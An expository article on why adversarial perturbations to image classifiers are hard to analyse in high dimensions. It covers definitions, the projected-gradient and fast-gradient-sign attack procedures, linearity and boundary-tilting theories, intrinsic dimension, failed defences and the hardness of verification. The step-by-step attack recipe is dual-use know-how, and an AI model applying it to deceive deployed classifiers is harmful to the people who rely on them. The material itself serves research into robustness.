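# Why high-dimensional inputs make adversarial perturbations hard to analyse

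## Adversarial perturbations and the meanings of dimension

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Someone with access to such a model can take a photograph it labels correctly and, with changes too slight to see, make the model put it in a different class.

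Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network return a chosen wrong label, and the search succeeded for every network and image they tried. One of their networks misread only 1.64% of handwritten test digits, but its accuracy on its own training images fell to zero under changes that averaged 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1). The same network made no errors under random noise of 0.1, nearly twice that size.

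Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which they presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017. They noted that earlier studies of evasion dealt only with linear classifiers and a few others of simple shape. Their method needed only a classifier whose output varies smoothly with its input. They used it to alter an image of a 3 until a linear classifier labelled it 7. They also found that adding five to ten keywords to a malicious PDF file almost always got it past a linear detector.

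More than a decade later, the problem remains unsolved. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider neural networks still far less robust than human vision and call the geometric reasons mysterious.

### Images as points, and the size of a change

A digital image is a list of d numbers, with one brightness value per pixel if the image is grey and three (red, green, blue) if it is in colour. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. Images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A colour photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for models trained on the large collection ImageNet, has d = 150,528. Dividing each brightness by its maximum, 255, puts every number between 0 and 1, so each image is a point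 in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A classifier divides that cube into regions, one for each label, which meet at a surface called the decision boundary. A perturbation is an arrow from one point of the cube to another.

Researchers measure the length of that arrow in several ways. The l2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The l-infinity size is the largest change to any one coordinate. Mean squared change is the squared l2 size divided by d, which allows comparison between images of different sizes. Epsilon is the limit on whichever measure an analysis uses.

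For any perturbation, the l2 size is at least the l-infinity size and at most √d times the l-infinity size. Salvatore and colleagues give the usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 as 8/255, or about 0.0314. If a perturbation changes all 3,072 coordinates by that amount, each squared change is 0.00098, their sum is 3.02, and the l2 size is √3.02, or 1.74. An l2 limit of 1.74 would also allow a perturbation that changes only three coordinates, each from 0 to 1, even though this exceeds the l-infinity limit. A result about one kind of size therefore carries over only loosely to the other, and more loosely as d grows.

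| Image | d | l2 size if every coordinate changes by 8/255 | Change per coordinate if an l2 size of 1 spreads evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.88 | 9.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 1.74 | 4.6/255 |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.66/255 |

The mean squared change in the third column is 0.00098 in every row. Successful attacks often need much less. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or about 0.26 to 2.6 brightness levels out of 255 per coordinate. None of these measures captures how different two images look to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large l2 size and no visible difference. Theorists use these measures because they are simple and a small enough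 value guarantees that two images look alike.

### How an attack finds a perturbation

Projected gradient descent is the standard attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made it central to the field in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. The attack uses the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. For an l-infinity limit, the procedure is as follows.

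1. Start from a random point within epsilon of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: a list of d slopes, one for each coordinate, which show whether raising that coordinate would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by a small fixed step, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. Any coordinate that has strayed more than epsilon from its original value goes back to the limit.
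5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising or the iterations run out.

In symbols, with L for the loss, y for the correct label, α for the step and Π for the projection, each round computes

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old, y)) ).

With epsilon at 8/255 and a step size of 2/255, a coordinate that starts at its original value can reach the limit in four rounds. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) states that the projection must also keep the result a valid input, which for images means values between 0 and 1. The fast gradient sign method is an attack that needs less computation because it takes only one step, of size epsilon.

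A neural network's loss has many local maxima as a function of its input, so an attacker who follows the gradient uphill could in principle get stuck at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal loss. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better. The evidence supports the conjecture for the networks they examined, though they allowed that there might be isolated higher maxima that gradients do not reveal.

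An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust there, because it can't try every allowed perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under all of these perturbations, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the share that survives a battery of attacks as an upper bound on it. Many defences have looked strong until someone wrote a better attack.

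### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Theorists have made the "wrong answer" in the informal definition precise in different ways. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed input, h the classifier, and c the true labelling. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions then in use by what each compares with h(x′), the classifier's answer on the changed input.

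| Definition | x′ is an adversarial example if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the model's answer changes |
| Error set | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the model is wrong about the changed input |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the model's answer differs from the original input's true label |

The error set contains every input that the model misclassifies. Under the error-set definition, x has an adversarial perturbation if some small change to x moves it into this set.

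The three agree when the model classifies x correctly and no allowed perturbation changes the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for an accurate model and an invisible change to a photograph, but we cannot assume them in a theorem about every classifier or every point in a cube.

If a grey image's true label is "light" when its average brightness exceeds 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, a classifier that applies exactly this rule is perfect. Lowering every pixel by 0.002 in an image with average brightness 0.501 reduces the average to 0.499 and switches the classifier's answer from "light" to "dark". The changed image is an adversarial example under the prediction-change definition, and also under the corrupted-instance definition, because the original's true label was "light". It is not one under the error-set definition, because "dark" is the correct label for the changed image. A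 perfect classifier has an empty error set, so it has no adversarial examples under that definition.

The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the classifier's threshold is slightly wrong, at 0.499, and the same image is lowered to an average of 0.4995, the model still answers "light", which was correct for the original. Only the error-set definition counts the altered image as an adversarial example, because the answer should have changed but did not.

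Diochnos and colleagues showed how much the definitions can disagree on inputs made of random bits, where the true rule is "yes if all of these particular bits are 1". Suppose the true rule involves 4 bits and the learned rule involves 40. Under their formulas, changing the learned rule's answer takes an average of 20 bit flips, which makes the rule look robust, but reaching an input that it misclassifies takes an average of at most 5. They argue for the error-set definition as the default because it alone guarantees a mistake. However, the resulting theorems apply only to classifiers that already make some errors. Experimenters mostly use the corrupted-instance definition, because a test set includes the true label c(x) for the original input but no label for the perturbed input x′.

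### Ambient dimension, intrinsic dimension and codimension

The number d counts the coordinates of an input, which can be larger than the number of independent ways in which real inputs vary. For example, locating an ant in a room takes three numbers, so the ambient dimension is 3. If the ant never leaves a sheet of paper rolled loosely into a spiral, two numbers are enough, one along the sheet and one across it, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is 2. Codimension is the difference between the two dimensions, here 1, which means that at any point on the paper there is one independent direction that leads off it. Bending the sheet doesn't change these dimensions, but it can bring two points on neighbouring turns of the spiral close together through the air while they remain far apart along the paper.

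If the same sheet is placed in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, its intrinsic dimension is still 2, but its codimension is 782. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) drew attention to how this high codimension affects robustness in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. The sheet is only two-dimensional, but the set of all points within epsilon of it has the full dimension d. A classifier can be right everywhere on the sheet and wrong a short distance away in any of a great many directions.

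The manifold hypothesis is the idea that real data lie on or near such a surface. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, discuss a set of 698 images of a sculpted face that shows why the hypothesis is plausible. Each image has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) varied, so the intrinsic dimension should be 3 and the codimension 4,093.

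Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of ordinary photographs in advance, and estimates of it conflict. One family of methods estimates it from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a data point. Doubling the radius takes in four times as many points on a flat sheet, and 2^m times as many in m dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used an estimator of this type in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* and obtained 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used.

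A newer method uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Close to the data, the corrections such a model makes point back towards the surface, so the number of independent directions among them estimates the codimension. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses this method and reports dimensions from 66 to 120 for the ten MNIST digits. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the neighbour-based estimates as severe underestimates. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators on images of the digit 1 alone and got dimensions from 7.9 to 84.7.

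Neighbour counts are likely to underestimate intrinsic dimension. Salvatore and colleagues point out that one such method does so unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. Noise pushes estimates up by adding spurious variation. It is still safe to conclude that intrinsic dimension is far below d, since even 152 out of 784 leaves a codimension of 632. The exact value is less certain, but it matters in theory because some bounds on the number of training examples grow exponentially with intrinsic dimension, so a dimension of 10 and a dimension of 100 give enormously different bounds.

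### What a theory should explain

A theory of adversarial perturbations has to explain why they exist in models that classify ordinary test images well, when random noise of the same size has so little effect. It should also predict how small they can be and how the smallest size changes with d, which depends on the measure of size. If an l2 size of 1 is enough at every d, the mean squared change is 1/d, which falls from about 0.0013 for an MNIST digit to 0.0000066 for a 224 by 224 photograph.

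The hardest question is whether any classifier avoids adversarial perturbations, and what that question means depends on how they are defined. Under the error-set definition, a perfect classifier always avoids them, so the question becomes how rare a model's errors must be before most inputs are a safe distance from any error. Under the other two definitions, the answer depends on how far apart the classes are. In the brightness task, "light" and "dark" touch, so no accurate classifier can be robust near the boundary between them.

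Several of the best-known explanations for adversarial perturbations in high dimensions rely on concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that holds a fair share of the probability. Other explanations focus on how thinly the data fills the input space or on how neural networks are built. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that perturbations became easier to construct as image resolution rose, but they leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

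## How many tiny changes add up to a large one

A linear classifier multiplies each of an input's d coordinates by a fixed weight, adds the products to get a score, w·x, and compares that score with a threshold. Here x is the input and w is the list of weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this model to argue that high dimension is enough to make a classifier vulnerable.

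Suppose an attacker may change each coordinate by at most epsilon. The score rises fastest if the attacker adds epsilon wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Every coordinate then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε · a · d,

where a is the average absolute weight. The limit on each coordinate stays the same as d grows, but the number of contributions rises, so the shift grows in proportion to d if a holds steady. In an image with enough pixels, changes near the limit of what an 8-bit file can record can add up to a large change in the score.

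### Why random noise does so little

Random noise of the same size has a much weaker effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If a coin toss decides whether each coordinate goes up or down by ε, the average shift is zero and the typical shift is ε√(w₁² + … + w_d²). If every weight has absolute value a, the typical shift is ε · a · √d, and the worst case is larger by a factor of √d. The table uses ε = 8/255 and weights of 0.01 or −0.01.

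| d | Worst-case shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.25 | 0.0088 | 28 |
| 3,072 | 0.96 | 0.017 | 55 |
| 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 | 388 |

Equal weights give the largest possible ratio. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio is about 0.8√d, or 44 and 310 in the last two rows. If only one weight differs from zero, the ratio is 1, because only that coordinate affects the output under either kind of change.

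Goodfellow and colleagues found that training networks on MNIST digits with random noise gave little protection against adversarial examples. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of these examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

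Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them largely from linear parts because these are easier to train. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that networks are therefore linear enough for the same argument to apply, and devised the one-step fast gradient sign method to test this. With epsilon at 0.25, the method raised a linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s and 7s apart from 1.6% to 99%. With epsilon at 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 photographs. These perturbations are large, but a single step would not work so reliably if the gradient changed sharply near each image.

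### Curved decision boundaries

The √d gap can also be described geometrically, in a way that extends to nonlinear classifiers. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary. If an input is at distance r from the boundary, a straight path at an angle θ to the shortest path has length r/cos θ. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d. A random path to the boundary is therefore about √d times as long as the shortest one.

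Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases between these extremes by restricting the attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace. They proved that, for a linear classifier, the shortest successful perturbation within that subspace has an l2 size close to r√(d/m) with high probability. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does.

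To measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes, they considered, at each point of the boundary, the largest ball that touches it there and lies entirely on one side, and did the same for the other side. The curvature is 1/R, where R is the smallest radius of all these balls, so a flat boundary has curvature zero. If R is large enough compared with r, the √(d/m) rule still holds up to modest constant factors.

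The proof needs a very flat boundary. For m = d/100, R must be at least 500 times r. For a single random direction, R must be more than 5d times r, which is over 750,000 times r for a 224 by 224 photograph. Fawzi and colleagues looked at two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks instead of estimating R, which is hard in high dimensions. In these slices, the boundaries were nearly flat except where boundaries between different pairs of classes met.

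Their measurements followed the rule more closely than the proof guarantees. In four image classifiers of the time, with m = d/100, the smallest perturbation in a random subspace was on average 10.4 to 11.0 times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, where the rule predicts 10. They also built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different places and sizes. It changed a network's answer without visibly changing the picture.

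The rule gives the ratio between two distances but does not determine r. A classifier could have a large r and an even larger tolerance for random noise. To show that high dimension causes adversarial perturbations, one also has to show that r shrinks as d grows.

### How gradients grow with input size

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected the original argument by showing that the average weight shrinks as d grows. Before training, engineers usually draw a neuron's weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer. The average absolute weight of a neuron that reads the whole image is then about 1/√d, so the worst-case shift ε · a · d grows like √d. Going from a CIFAR-10 photograph to one of 224 by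 224 pixels therefore multiplies the shift by 7, instead of the 49 given by the original argument.

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. An l-infinity perturbation of small size epsilon can raise the loss by about epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so we need to know how large a typical entry is. The following derivation estimates this for a ReLU network with random starting weights.

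1. A path leads from an input coordinate to an output through one neuron in each layer. The slope of the output with respect to that coordinate is a sum over all paths whose ReLUs are active, and each path contributes the product of its weights.
2. Different weights are uncorrelated and average zero. When one squares the sum and takes the average, the products of different paths vanish and only the square of each path's own contribution remains.
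3. A weight into a neuron with n inputs has variance 2/n, and the proof assumes that each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights. Each step along a path therefore contributes a factor of 2/n × 1/2 = 1/n.
4. The number of paths cancels every one of these factors except the first layer's, which is 1/d.

With one hidden layer of 500 neurons, for example, each input coordinate has 500 paths to the output, and each path contributes 1/d × 1/500 to the average squared slope. These contributions add up to 1/d, and the total is the same for a hidden layer of any size.

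A typical slope is therefore about 1/√d, and the sum of d absolute slopes grows like √d. The Euclidean length of the gradient stays the same as d grows, so an l2 perturbation of fixed length has about the same effect at every d, even though its mean squared change falls like 1/d. The result covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the image, but not networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Most modern image classifiers have residual connections.

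The random-weight assumptions no longer hold after training, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. On test images, the sum of absolute slopes still grew in proportion to √d. Networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable, although accuracy on unperturbed images did not change. Training on adversarial examples weakened the growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

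Copying the pixels added no information. A network that first averaged each block of copies back into one pixel would have been exactly as robust to l-infinity perturbations as at the original size, so the extra vulnerability came from the networks and how they were trained. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the growth did not occur on the training images, where the slopes shrank during training and became independent of d. They suggest that a network tends to revert to its large initial gradients away from the training images.

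### Whether a larger image is easier to attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument leaves out half of the comparison. A larger shift in the score matters only if the score has not moved further from the threshold as well. With t for the threshold, the smallest l-infinity perturbation that brings a linear classifier to its boundary is exactly

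ε* = |w·x − t| / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the denominator grows with d. If the numerator grows equally fast, a larger image is no easier to attack.

Tanay and Griffin tested this by stretching MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which raises d from 784 to 40,000. At each size, they trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. The l2 size of the perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of test digits rose from 4.6 to 31. But the root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.164 in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones, so the perturbations were about equally visible.

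Stretching the image turns each pixel into about 51 copies. If the copies are exact, each keeps the original weight, and the threshold scales to match, then the numerator and denominator of ε* both grow 51-fold and ε* does not change. The l2 distance to the boundary grows by a factor of √51, or about 7.1, which predicts a rise from 4.6 to 33, close to the measured 31. The typical shift from random noise also grows only 7.1-fold, while the score grows 51-fold. The gap between random and worst-case perturbations therefore widens as the √d rule requires, but this is because the larger image tolerates more random noise, not because the attack is stronger.

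Whether ε* shrinks as coordinates are added depends on how fast the score moves away from the threshold. In the stretched digits, every new pixel repeats part of the difference between a 3 and a 7, and the weights line up with that difference, so the score grows as fast as the effect of an attack on it, and ε* does not shrink. In a network with random weights, the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image. Most of the products in w·x cancel, so the score stays about the same size while the effect of an attack grows like √d, and ε* shrinks like 1/√d.

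Tanay and Griffin claim more generally that the score grows in proportion to d as long as the distributions of weights and pixels stay the same. This claim is too broad, because the random-weight case can satisfy the condition up to a change of scale and still behave differently. But their example does refute the claim that a high d alone is enough.

Trained networks do not follow this example. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged their photographs in much the same way, their networks became more vulnerable, unlike the support vector machine. This matches the trend that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported.

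### Boundary tilting

A linear classifier can have 10,000 input coordinates and no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin showed this with two made-up classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on these images gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to each pixel in the right half. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, which anyone can see.

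They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise and trained two versions of the classifier. One had regularisation, a training penalty that discourages a model from fitting every detail of its data. It misclassified some of the noise images but stayed robust. The other had no penalty and fitted all the training images, including the noise. Barely perceptible changes to an image could now fool it, and these changes looked like the fine-grained patterns that fool deep networks.

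Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that the second classifier's boundary had tilted. If data vary widely from left to right and hardly at all up and down, a vertical boundary between the classes can rotate until it lies almost flat along the data and still leave nearly every point on its original side. A short vertical move is then enough to cross it. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 along the data and one-millionth across it. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of points but brings a typical point about six times closer to the boundary. The tilt hardly affects accuracy on ordinary data, and high-dimensional images have many low-variance directions in which a boundary can tilt.

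On the real 3s and 7s, as regularisation weakened, the boundary turned steadily away from the one midway between the average 3 and the average 7. The angle between the two boundaries rose from 5% to 92% of a right angle, and test error was lowest at an intermediate angle. Regularisation could also fail, as it did after a standard preprocessing step that rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. The resulting classifier had 1.5% test error, but a perturbation of l2 size around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. The rescaling had magnified directions in which the data contained almost nothing but rounding error.

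Tanay and Griffin proposed that deep networks have a curved version of the same fault, but proved nothing about them. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) derived exact formulas for perturbations that leave the true label unchanged. They found that even for linear classifiers, the effect of extra parameters depends on the regime and on how one measures vulnerability.

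### How linear trained networks are

A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear inside each one. If adversarial perturbations came from linearity in the strictest sense, an image and its adversarial example would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they do not, and that the fast gradient sign direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. The paper concluded that this falsifies the linear explanation. But counting regions is a strict test, because a network can be almost linear along a path that crosses many regions if its slopes change little at each border.

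In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) directly measured the departure from linearity in seven image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for a classifier or other program to use. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared each encoder's actual response to a perturbation with the response its gradients predict. Along random directions, the prediction was typically off by more than 10% once the root-mean-square change reached 0.05 to 0.31 of a grey level (one step on the scale from 0 to 255). Rounding an image to whole grey levels introduces an error of about 0.29 on the same measure.

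The linear approximation failed at smaller changes in the direction where the gradients predict the largest response than in random directions. It predicts a response there 130 to 220 times as large as in a random direction. At a change of about one grey level, the median response in that direction was less than a fifth of the prediction in every encoder, while the response along random directions was larger than predicted. Going by these medians, the response was actually at most about 40 times as large as in a random direction. The linear argument therefore greatly overstates this ratio at the sizes that attacks commonly use, such as 8 grey levels.

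Much smaller perturbations can also change a label, and a linear approximation of the classifier is more accurate at those sizes. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear, steps just past the nearest predicted boundary, and repeats if the label has not changed. If the prediction were exact, the first step would always succeed. It succeeded on only 8.5% to 39.4% of images across four classifiers, but typically moved the scores 66% to 94% of the predicted distance, with a change of about a tenth of a grey level. The attack usually needed at most a few more steps. Gradients therefore give the attacker a useful direction even where the distance they predict is wrong.

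This also helps explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had earlier found that the average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly across many training methods. Gradient size can rank networks by vulnerability even if it doesn't predict how a network will respond to a particular perturbation.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected a trade-off between linear models, which are easy to train, and more nonlinear ones, which resist attack. Results from networks trained on adversarial examples do not support this. In the encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, the strongest adversarial training cut the predicted response to random perturbations about 40-fold, but the range over which the prediction held hardly changed. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that adversarial training made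 the boundaries around CIFAR-10 photographs flatter and more distant. The robust networks also had smaller gradients than the vulnerable ones, so a flat boundary does not in itself make a network vulnerable.

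## Why sampling, attacks and exact checking leave most of the space unexamined

Showing that a model is robust at an image requires ruling out every allowed perturbation, and the number of perturbations grows exponentially with the input dimension d.

### Counting the candidates

On CIFAR-10, the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 coordinates rise or fall by up to 8 grey levels. If every coordinate starts at least 8 levels from both 0 and 255, each can take 17 values, giving 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, possible images. The allowed cube has 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, corners, where every coordinate takes one of its two extreme values. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶.

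The signs of a linear classifier's weights identify the worst corner, so searching the others is unnecessary. A network's gradient changes from one input to another, so this shortcut fails, and the worst point may not be a corner.

Even if the network is known to be smooth, testing the whole allowed cube takes too many tests. Suppose its Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in output to change in input) were small enough for each test result to hold for every image within 4/255 of the one tested. Each test would then cover a cube half as wide as the allowed one. Covering the allowed cube would take two of these smaller cubes along every coordinate, or 2³⁰⁷² tests in total.

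### Random steps

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r, and a tester takes a step of length 2r in a random direction. The step reaches the boundary only if it moves at least r along the shortest path to the boundary, so the cosine of the angle between the step and that path must be at least 1/2. In d dimensions, a comparison of volumes shows that the share of directions whose cosine with a given direction is at least t is at most exp(−dt²/2), so the probability that the step reaches the boundary is at most exp(−d/8).

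1. Take a ball of radius 1 and keep only the part that lies in directions with cosine t or more. This cone-shaped piece holds the same share of the ball's volume as those directions do of all directions.
2. If t is no more than 0.7, the piece fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − t²).
3. Volume in d dimensions scales with the d-th power of the radius, so the share is at most (1 − t²)^(d/2).
4. Because 1 − t² never exceeds exp(−t²), the share is at most exp(−dt²/2).

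With t = 1/2 and d = 3,072, the bound is exp(−384), which is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶. Steps must be far longer than r to cross the boundary with any regularity.

| d | Chance that a step of 2r crosses, at most | Chance that a step of 10r crosses, at most | Step length with a 16% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.02 | 28r |
| 3,072 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 55r |
| 150,528 | 10⁻⁸¹⁷¹ | 10⁻³²⁶ | 388r |

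Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a similar bound for perturbations drawn evenly from a ball and then tested trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes and trained a separate network to tell each pair apart. In the median pair, a gradient attack fooled the network on 90% of test images. For each of these images, they then drew 2,000 random perturbations, limiting their l2 size to a multiple of the attack's. At least one of the 2,000 changed the answer for 0.17% of the images when the limit was twice the attack's size, 2.6% when it was five times and 41% when it was ten times. On two ImageNet classifiers, where d is 150,528, random perturbations of up to ten times the attack's size changed the answer for only 2.5% and 1.4% of the images.

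These rates are low, but they would be even lower if the boundary were flat. For d = 3,072, 2,000 draws at ten times the distance to a flat boundary should succeed on at most about 0.02% of images. Either the boundaries curve towards the image in some directions, or the attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest error. An overestimate of about 60% would account for the 41%.

The argument also needs r to stay the same as d grows. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which typical points move closer to the boundary in higher dimensions, and adding random noise kept producing errors at a steady rate. When the distance does not shrink, a classifier can pass extensive testing and still make errors close to typical points. In the two-spheres model, such errors can remain even after 20 million error-free samples.

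### Attacks, and defences that failed

An attack that follows gradients searches far more efficiently than one that takes random steps, but it still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Many published defences raised this bound without making the model more robust. Some made the gradients vanish, which stalled standard attacks but left the errors in place. Other researchers found those errors by adapting the attack to the defence, for example by replacing the part of the model that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation.

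To limit this problem, the public leaderboard RobustBench scores every defence with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use gradients while others use only the model's outputs. It also accepts results from stronger attacks that outsiders tailor to a particular model. Its maintainers count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and say it is still unclear which approaches work. Three defences from 2019 and 2020 on its CIFAR-10 list classify 89% to 94% of ordinary test images correctly, but at most 0.3% under attack with perturbations of size 8/255.

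In April 2026 the leader on that list was a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 using 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71% under attack, so about one image in five goes from right to wrong. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack. An add-on called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, seemed to raise the leader's score under attack to 75.28%, but a tailored attack then cut that to 73.10%, below the score without the add-on.

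A proof of robustness would supply the missing lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists one small network with such a proof. The proof guarantees the correct answer on 32.24% of test images, and the network still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unperturbed images correctly.

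### Exact verification

An exact verifier determines whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. Within a single linear region of a ReLU network, the set of active ReLUs is fixed, so this check is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The difficulty is the number of regions. One hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs can divide a plane into 500,501 regions, a 20-dimensional space into about 3 × 10⁴¹, and a space of 1,000 or more dimensions into 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Practical verifiers only need to consider the regions that allowed perturbations can reach, and they save time by discarding large groups of regions at once.

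Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Therefore, unless P = NP, no algorithm can handle every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Hardness proofs of this type usually let the input dimension d grow with the network, so they do not show whether the problem becomes manageable when d is small.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies the basic problem of deciding whether a network's output is positive for at least one input. For a network with input dimension d, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, checking every linear region takes time that grows roughly like n^((ℓ−1)d). The paper proves that for a fixed number of layers, every algorithm needs an exponent that grows in proportion to d in the worst case. The proof assumes the exponential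 time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles require exponential time. It takes a known hard problem, choosing one person from each of k groups so that all those chosen know each other, and converts it into a two-layer network whose input dimension is proportional to k. An algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than d would therefore solve that problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

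This makes it less likely that the low intrinsic dimension of real data will make verification easy. Even if a verifier could restrict a network to 20 directions, checking 1,000 neurons would still take far too much computation in the worst case. Froese and colleagues also proved that approximating the Lipschitz constant to within any fixed factor is hard for networks with three or more layers.

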